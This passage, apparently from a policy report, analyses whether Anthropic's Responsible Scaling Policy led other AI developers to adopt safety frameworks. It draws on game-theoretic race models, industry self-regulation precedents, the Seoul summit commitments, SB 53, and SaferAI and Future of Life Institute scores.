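
Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk.

The table supports Ellen's complaint about adding a competitor. It also implies that a developer trusting only itself with the technology will take more risks to win, because such a developer has high enmity in this sense.

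But this race does not produce free-riding. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams cutting their safety a little at a time in response to each other, and on their assumptions teams would also raise it in response to each other. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and e and μ are both 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team could bind itself to 0.8, the other's best reply would be about 0.69, since it could now win without rushing so much. The chance of disaster would fall to about 27%. The careful team would win only 39% of the time instead of half, but it would be better off because its wins would be much less likely to end in disaster.

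But the careful team would have to keep its word. Once its rival had moved to 0.69, the careful team would do best by dropping to about 0.61. A rival that expected this would relax less, which is one reason a promise the leader can rewrite may have little effect on a race.

The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It also assumes that the race ends when one team wins, after which only the winner's safety matters. Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In such a race, a company can keep earning money in second place, so it has less reason to gamble, but a careless company in fourth place can also cause a disaster.

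### When cooperation pays

Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, asked what would lead companies to cooperate on safety. By cooperation they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while competing on everything else. A company's decision depends on p, its estimate of the chance that the other company will cooperate, and on four payoffs. Call the payoff A if both cooperate, B if it cooperates alone, C if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and D if neither cooperates. It will cooperate if

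pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D

The five conditions that favour cooperation follow from this inequality. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other (a high p), gain a lot from mutual cooperation (a high A) and lose little if they cooperate but the other side doesn't (a B that is not too low). It is also more likely when they gain little by exploiting the other side's cooperation (a low C) and suffer badly if everyone defects (a low D).

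Suppose, for illustration, that A is 3, B is 0, C is 4 and D is 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the company will defect however much it trusts the other. If a law or a customer boycott reduces C to 2, the company will cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If shared research also raises B, the payoff from cooperating alone, to 0.5, the company will cooperate if it thinks the chance of the other cooperating is above one in three.

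A safety leader can raise p by visibly cooperating. But in the first version of this example, no amount of trust helps until something changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues gave a similar explanation of why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, although they too gain by reaching the market early. Regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

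More trust in a rival can make a company less willing to cooperate. Askell and colleagues noted that this happens in an anti-coordination game, where each side prefers to do the opposite of the other. Free-riding on a good reputation can work this way. If one careful company is enough to keep regulators calm, a rival that is sure of Anthropic's commitment has less reason to make its own.

Askell and colleagues also recommended that companies open more of their development to outside scrutiny. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because that finding concerns information about capability, whereas trust depends mainly on what companies reveal about their safety practices. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since the same test results in a system card often show competitors both how careful a developer has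 been and how capable its new model is.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Other industries have a longer record on this question. In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In polls, most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

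The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) identified collective action problems in the programme.

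King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether it worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members in 1990, as were those that polluted more than others in their line of business.

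Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster. One possible explanation is that members had reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start than they were.

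King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care could act as a "smoke screen". Before the programme, outsiders could learn something about a company from how it responded to criticism. Once every member had adopted the same codes, it was hard to tell the careless companies from the careful ones. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

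The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years. It improved faster after 1990, but mostly because of companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to those companies. If so, the careful members raised standards among outsiders, who could not cite membership in their defence, while weaker members made little effort.

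The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, teams from INPO and other power companies review every plant about every two years and give the results directly to its chief executive. A plant's rating affects its insurance premiums. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay opening them, until they fixed particular safety problems. James Ellis, who ran INPO, said its tools included confidentiality, numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry. INPO can therefore be blunt with a plant without publishing its grade.

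INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care moved towards outside checks after its disappointing first decade.

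American reactors improved under this system. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output, and by 2010 the figure was around 91%. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Ellis cited these figures in support of his own organisation, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since a reactor that keeps shutting down loses money. But INPO has lasted, and it helped the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

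Ellis was speaking to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which was investigating a disaster in the oil industry, where no such body existed. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission found that the industry's trade association had for years favoured voluntary practices and resisted a rule requiring companies to have a complete safety management system. One industry representative said that the association's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, workers on offshore rigs in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. Nothing yet on record for AI comes as close to a documented case of voluntary standards holding back a law.

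Frontier developers have some of the conditions that helped INPO, since there are few developers and an accident at one would probably hurt the others. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the nuclear companies' support for INPO to their recognising that any one company's actions affected them all. But regulation limited competition between those companies, while AI developers compete directly for customers and staff. AI developers also write their own thresholds and have no standard external audit, so their frameworks look more like Responsible Care. If the comparison holds, the most likely free-rider is a company that has published a respectable framework but does little to carry it out, because a company with no framework is easier to criticise.

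## Did the first policy cause the later ones, or did governments?

By the end of 2025, eleven companies had published a safety framework after Anthropic published its own. We would expect their publication dates to be scattered if Anthropic's example persuaded each of them, but to cluster around government requests if governments were the cause.

OpenAI published the first of the later policies, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Magic, a start-up working on coding models, published a policy in July. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only these three besides Anthropic's, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates a framework by Naver, a South Korean internet company, to the same year. Most of the others came out close together. Meta, Microsoft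 and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), and so did Cohere, a Canadian developer. By March, METR also listed Nvidia, the Emirati company G42 and a draft from xAI.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Months after the Seoul summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | – |
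| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | – |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | 0 |
| Magic | July 2024 | 10 | 2 |
| Naver | 2024 | 15 at most | 7 at most |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere | February 2025 | 17 | 9 |
| G42, Nvidia, xAI (draft) | By March 2025 | 18 at most | 10 at most |

The last column matters because sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the date of that next summit, in Paris, as February 10–11, 2025. Four more companies made the same promise later. All twelve companies with frameworks are among these twenty.

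In the eight months between the RSP and the Seoul summit, two of the other nineteen companies published a framework. Over the next ten months, nine of the remaining seventeen did, seven of them in early 2025. In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve companies as in March, although xAI had replaced its draft with a finished version in August.

Meta published its framework nine months after it made a promise to governments, in the month the promise fell due. That deadline explains the timing better than pressure from a leader does, although Adler used Meta's 17-month delay to show how slowly such pressure can work. The deadline is less useful for explaining why Meta published at all, since Meta may already have meant to write a framework and just finished it in time for Paris.

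### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarizes the main promises companies made there. Companies would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They would not develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

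Each company could decide for itself which risks were intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The promises were voluntary, so a company that broke them risked its reputation but not a fine. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it a world first for so many leading companies from different parts of the globe to accept the same commitments.

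Shortly after the Paris deadline, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept their promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta had just published a framework, so publishing one was not enough to meet the Midas Project's standard.

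An easier test is whether a company published a framework of any kind. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty had not. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published none: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The other two are partial cases that a generous count would pass. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

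Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they made the promise at the summit, so the promise can explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes all twelve as following the summit, which slightly overstates the summit's influence.

Little had changed by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on evidence up to June 3, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no published framework. The institute had listed Z.ai as having one in November 2025, but METR's list from about the same time did not include it. The best figure for late 2026 is therefore still twelve companies with published frameworks, unless one of the other six signatories has published one since METR's count.

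Some sources count thirteen developers with frameworks. Williams and colleagues reached that number by including Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, whereas METR counts only companies. The laboratory released its framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise. The laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments, and it intended its framework partly as a template for other developers to adopt.

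The signatories also promised to do more than publish their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented. In November 2025, it had rated xAI's as substantially implemented too. These ratings depend partly on what companies report about themselves.

### Why Chinese developers did not follow

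Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise as Meta and Microsoft and could all read Anthropic's policy, but none of the three published a framework.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies agreed to test models before release and throughout their use, and to fix the problems they found. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which called for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

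Outsiders can see little of the work behind these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations.

Chinese developers also had to satisfy a regulator before Anthropic wrote its policy. Since August 2023, China has required companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers things like discrimination, individual rights and "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues consider China's current rules mainly about content and security rather than catastrophes, so a Chinese company that wants to please its government has little reason to publish a threshold for biological weapons.

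This comparison favours the view that governments matter more than a leader's example, because the Chinese signatories saw the example but had no government at home asking for a framework. Mistral fits that view less well. It is a French company and France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, but Mistral still published nothing, so a promise to a government was not enough by itself either.

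Meta, Microsoft and Amazon seem to have published their frameworks more from fear of breaking a public promise than from fear of the US government. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The three American companies published their frameworks a few weeks later, when the government was asking less of them.

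### Governments and advisers before the first policy

Government pressure began before Anthropic published its RSP. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how quickly the British position changed in 2023. In March the government judged that rules for systems like ChatGPT would be premature. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety, which he held at Bletchley Park in November. In July, two months before the RSP, seven American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

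Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. It also published guidance on what such policies should contain. Pistillo quotes its advice to define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. OpenAI published its framework the month after the summit. It may have been responding to the government's request, matching Anthropic, or both.

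Developers also had reason to expect laws. In February 2024 the British government said it anticipated that every country would eventually want binding rules on the most capable models. A company that expected such rules might publish a framework to influence them or to show that it could manage the risks itself, and it would have had the same motives if Anthropic had never published its policy.

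Governments lacked a design in early 2023. The design came largely from METR, which had begun as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR dates the concept to its own work in 2023 and describes the first policy as a pilot of it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic developed the RSP with METR, which published a broader proposal later in the month the RSP came out. Because Anthropic published first, it looks more like the inventor than it was. Without Anthropic, METR would still have had a proposal and could have taken it to another company.

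Other advisers helped later adopters directly. In a talk published as *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, mentioned that SaferAI had co-written G42's framework. G42 had made a promise in Seoul and hired or found experts who knew how to keep it. They may have consulted Anthropic's policy, but it was probably not the reason they wrote the framework.

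The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gave its members similar help. It published technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice, partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). All six members that Zhang and colleagues name (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) have published frameworks, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories. The association's help may explain the difference, but its members are also large companies that get a lot of public attention, and they would probably have done better anyway.

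People also carried ideas between organizations. Amodei, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving worked together at OpenAI on an early paper about training language models from human preferences. Amodei later founded Anthropic, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and Irving moved to DeepMind and then to the British government's AI Safety Institute. People who had discussed the same problems for years might well design similar policies without copying one another. This makes it harder to credit any one employer with the idea, though it can't explain why Amazon and Microsoft published their policies in the same month.

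### Laws that arrived after the frameworks

Three sets of rules now call for safety frameworks, including laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. It took effect on January 1, 2026, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect a year after SB 53.

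The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to set up a "Safety and Security Framework" before they put their riskiest models on the market. Those that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

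All twelve companies had published a framework before Newsom signed SB 53. The laws could have caused those frameworks only if companies expected the laws, as some probably did. Just before the Paris summit, Pistillo noted that a draft of the European code already included a commitment to adopt a framework, so a company selling in Europe could see that it would soon need something similar.

That explanation does not fully account for Meta's behavior. Meta fought SB 1047, declined to sign the European code and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), opposed the RAISE Act through groups it belonged to. Yet it published a framework before any of these laws could require one. Mistral signed the code without publishing a framework. It may have an internal one, since the duty to set up a framework is separate from the duty to publish it.

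The laws probably matter more for keeping frameworks in place than for creating them. A large developer covered by SB 53 can no longer withdraw its framework when competition gets harder. But it can separate what the law requires from what it does voluntarily. Anthropic published a compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the RSP as a separate policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go further.

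Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the companies it covers to have a framework, so a company's having one is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic's example influenced it. If the example still has an effect, it should appear in the parts of the framework that no law requires. But Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025) reported that companies were unsure which policies they had to disclose, and how to do so without revealing trade secrets.

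### Signs that companies copied

The most direct support for Anthropic's account comes from Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies had modelled their frameworks on the RSP. They are well placed to know, because GovAI follows these policies closely. However, they made the remark in passing, while worrying about what other companies would do after Anthropic weakened its policy, and they did not name the companies or show which passages drew on the RSP.

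OpenAI's timing is barely consistent with copying Anthropic. Amodei worked part-time on the RSP for three months. If OpenAI had started on the day Anthropic published and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in December 2023, when its framework appeared. It could also have finished then by starting that summer and working more slowly.

When METR first compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in August 2024, it found the same basic design in all three. These are the most informative cases because the companies wrote their policies before the Seoul commitments existed. After that, any signatory that kept its promises would produce thresholds, planned responses and a condition for stopping, even if nobody there had read the RSP. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have taken the structure from METR's public proposal, so the resemblance suggests a common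 source but doesn't show which one.

The policies' wording offers more evidence of influence. The RSP's weapons threshold concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree. OpenAI's April 2025 framework refers to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Microsoft's describes a medium-skilled attacker as someone with, for example, "STEM education". The later companies could have borrowed from the RSP, but a biosecurity expert might also suggest similar phrases to any company that asked.

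Other borrowings seem to come from Anthropic's competitors. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" sound like Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, much as OpenAI did in its first framework. Meta called its second version the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework", which resembles Anthropic's title, but it also promised there to publish a "model spec", which is OpenAI's term. The European code, which Meta refused to sign, also uses the phrase "model specification", so Meta might have taken the term from there instead.

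Later adopters appear to have drawn on several published examples. That is some evidence for a race to the top, since companies were clearly reading each other's policies, but it means the credit is shared among several companies. Anthropic deserves some credit for what others took from OpenAI and Google DeepMind only if those two had followed Anthropic. How far companies copied the demanding parts of the policies, as well as the vocabulary, is a separate question.

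### Influence that passed through governments

The two explanations overlap, because part of the government pressure came from the companies. In May 2023 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met Sunak, discussed the danger of human extinction and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one the following month. The companies were not the only source of the idea, since a House of Lords committee had proposed a summit on AI ethics in 2018.

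Ritchie and colleagues, who also work at GovAI, report that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. When Amazon published a framework in February 2025, it was keeping a promise to governments, but that promise partly described what three competitors were already doing. Anthropic's founders had something close to this in mind when they wanted an outside body to present the idea.

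Credit is hard to divide when both causes were necessary. Suppose Amazon would have published its policy only if it had an example to work from and a deadline to meet. Removing either would have prevented publication, so each was fully responsible, and it makes no sense to ask whether the example deserves 40% of the credit or 60%.

If METR's proposal or OpenAI's framework would have served just as well as an example, Amazon would have published even if Anthropic had not. In that case, companies' examples mattered a great deal, but Anthropic's mattered only if it made the others appear sooner. It may have done so. A government finds it easier to ask twenty companies for something when one of them has shown that it can be done, and the RSP was the only such policy when leaders met at Bletchley. Without it, the Seoul promises might have been vaguer or come at a later summit.

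Anthropic probably had more effect than governments on the form of the early frameworks and how soon they appeared, but governments probably had more effect on how many companies published one. The case for Anthropic's influence is weakest for the companies that published in early 2025. They had known about the RSP for well over a year and published when their promise to do so came due.

The laws show a similar mixture. Williams and Freund consider company frameworks a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's study covering the period to June 2026, found that state bills resembling existing industry practice had become law, while the strictest ones had failed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and can reasonably claim to have helped make it possible. But if legislators write into law what companies already do, the first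 policy may also have made it easier to pass a modest law and reject a stricter one.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, is trying to lead through government. In 2026 it published a proposal for federal rules eight days before Anthropic published its own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal had far more detail on overriding state laws than on methods for measuring risk. Anthropic proposed a government testing regime modelled on the one for aircraft. Congress could borrow from either proposal. If it wrote one company's practices into law, they would become a standard for competitors whether or not those competitors wanted to follow that company's example.

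## How much of the substance was copied

Most of the twelve frameworks share an outline. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and measures to protect model weights in eleven. But companies that follow the same outline can promise very different things. One may define its threshold precisely and name the person who has to act on it, while another leaves both to its managers' judgment.

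Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared the frameworks at this level of detail, judging each by how older industries such as nuclear power and aviation manage risk. They divided this standard into 65 criteria, such as whether a company says how often it will test its models. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Within each group, some criteria count more than others.

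Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20%, Microsoft and Amazon at 18%, xAI and Nvidia at 16%, Magic at 11%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI compared a young industry with others that have decades of practice.

SaferAI gave Anthropic's policy 34%, nearly twice the median, and a company that had copied it word for word would have scored the same. Timing explains part of the difference, because SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of the RSP and most rivals had published by then. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere had several other frameworks to learn from when they finished theirs, and they still scored between 8% and 21%. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), so the 34% applies to an older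 version.

### The best of every framework

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks. They took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. The result, which they call the "peer ceiling", was 54%, three times the median.

The four criteria on decision-making show how this works. Microsoft scored highest for naming who is responsible for each risk (75%), G42 for having a risk committee of senior managers (90%), and Nvidia for its emergency procedures (75%). Six companies shared the top score for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model (75%). The four criteria count equally, so the ceiling for decision-making is the average of these top scores, about 79%. The highest-scoring company, G42, reached only 54%, because it scored 0% for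 naming who is responsible and 50% for emergencies.

Every practice behind the 54% was already in some company's published framework, where competitors could read it. If companies had been copying each other's best provisions, the typical score would be much closer to 54%. Even Anthropic, the leader, scored 20 points below that, so it had not copied its rivals' best ideas either. Meta, for instance, gave more detailed scenarios of how a catastrophe might happen, and Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages.

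Still, 54% probably overstates what one company could achieve. Taking the highest of twelve scores tends to pick scores where the graders were too generous. A practice that suits one company may not suit another. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

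How much companies could copy also depends on the subject. In governance the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%, while in analysing risks the ceiling was 39% and the median 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. For example, no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, so there was none to copy. But banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and auditors, so governance is the better test of whether companies were willing to adopt a good practice once they had seen it.

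### Officers, boards and auditors

These are SaferAI's scores for eight governance practices at the five leading developers, with the best score among the other seven companies.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
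| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Board committee on risk | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Committee advising management | 10% | 90% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Risk committee of senior managers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

The risk officer is the clearest case of a practice that did not spread. Williams and Freund note that the first RSP committed Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version SaferAI graded, this person approved decisions to train or release models and oversaw how the company carried out the policy. At the British summit in 2023, Amodei had also urged other companies to make someone accountable. Yet eight of the other eleven companies scored 0% for this practice, and none scored above 25%. Cost is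 unlikely to be the reason, since companies of this size can easily afford one senior post.

Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is harder to copy because it depends on the company's unusual legal structure. Its absence at rival companies is therefore weaker evidence about their willingness to learn.

A committee of OpenAI's board could review management's decisions, and the board itself could reverse them. Anthropic sent its reports to its board but had no board committee for risk. OpenAI also had a standing Safety Advisory Group that reviewed test results and recommended what to do next, while Anthropic asked for advice case by case. The two companies scored within one point of each other overall, but each seems to have described its own institutions and borrowed little from the other's.

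The rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model spread much further. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for them. But this is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because such rules are part of the basic design of an if-then commitment and companies had promised much the same in Seoul.

The scores for testing schedules are more revealing. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing after which it had to test again. Naver, which promised to test every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold, scored 90%. Microsoft scored 75%, G42 and Magic 50% each, Google DeepMind 10%, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0%. If companies took the idea from Anthropic, the ones that did were not those competing to build the most capable models.

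Anthropic alone had the top score on six of the 65 criteria, including those for the risk officer, the oversight body and the testing schedule. On four of the six, the median for the other eleven companies was 0%. This comparison understates imitation, because a rival that had fully copied one of Anthropic's practices would have tied with it, and the criterion would not be among the six. But it does show that other companies had not matched much of what set Anthropic's policy apart.

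SaferAI graded companies only on what they promised in their frameworks, so a vague policy could score below a company's actual practice and a detailed one above it. Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance, for example, but its internal councils may work better than its framework suggests. xAI scored 75% for committing to tell the public about its risks, yet in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, after promising in its framework to share the results. SaferAI also had a stake in G42's score, which ranked third, because it had helped write G42's framework.

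### Promises that became vaguer

Companies can also remove substance from their frameworks after publishing them. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both companies' scores fell.

xAI's draft of February 2025 promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, published that August, said only that xAI "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The draft had committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and in the final version this too became something it "may" do. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, which it had released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

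Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025. The second version had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The third version used "historical rates" as the comparison, without a number. Google DeepMind also merged two cyberattack thresholds into one and dropped their numerical benchmarks. It had named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but now referred to an "appropriate governance function". It had also said it would update its safety arguments through further testing, but now said it might do so if necessary.

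But Google DeepMind also broadened its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only company to cover all four main risks they looked for, which were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The third version covers more dangers than earlier ones but gives less information about what the company would do at each threshold.

OpenAI had also dropped a useful commitment earlier. Its first framework included a team effort to find new kinds of risk, because its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. That commitment was gone by the time of SaferAI's study, in which no company scored above 10% for looking for unknown risks before releasing a model.

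xAI and Google DeepMind made their changes months before Anthropic rewrote its own policy, so Anthropic's rewrite did not cause them. The stricter RSP was still in force at the time, but its example was not enough to keep these two rivals' promises firm. Competition is one possible reason. Another is California's SB 53, which became law in the same month that Google DeepMind published the third version of its policy. Vague promises are harder to break, so they reduce a company's risk of a fine.

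The two companies may also have made some revisions in good faith, for example after learning that a threshold was in the wrong place. Stelling and colleagues could not tell, because neither company explained its changes. They noted that Anthropic, by contrast, published long explanations when it rewrote the RSP. Explaining revisions is therefore another Anthropic practice that these two rivals had not adopted.

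### Two summers of the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. Its reviewers grade each company in six areas, including testing for dangerous abilities, the harm its products already do and openness with the public. They use American school grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0, and average the six grades to get the company's overall score. The institute published editions in summer 2025, winter 2025 and summer 2026.

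| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Gap to Anthropic, summer 2025 | Gap to Anthropic, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 |

Three of the four rivals moved closer to Anthropic over the year, as they would in a race to the top, while xAI fell far behind. The average gap for the four was 1.10 points in both summers, because xAI's decline cancelled out the others' gains. This fits Adler's objection that pressure to improve does not affect every developer.

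OpenAI and Google DeepMind made all of their gains by winter 2025 and then slipped slightly. Meta made most of its gain afterwards, and the institute credited Meta's new framework with a more detailed account of how disasters might happen.

The gains are small. OpenAI's extra 0.18 points equal roughly one full letter grade in one of the six areas. Most of its gain came from "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its grade there rose from an F to a D+, while its grade for harm from current products fell from a B to a C. Its framework grade rose only from a C in 2025 to a C+ a year later. Anthropic's rose from a C to a B− over the same period, even though reviewers criticised it for withdrawing its pause commitment.

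Google DeepMind's progress looks more like catching up on substance. Its risk assessment grade rose from a C− to a C+, level with Anthropic's, and its framework grade rose from a D+ to a C, though that framework had earned a C+ in the winter edition.

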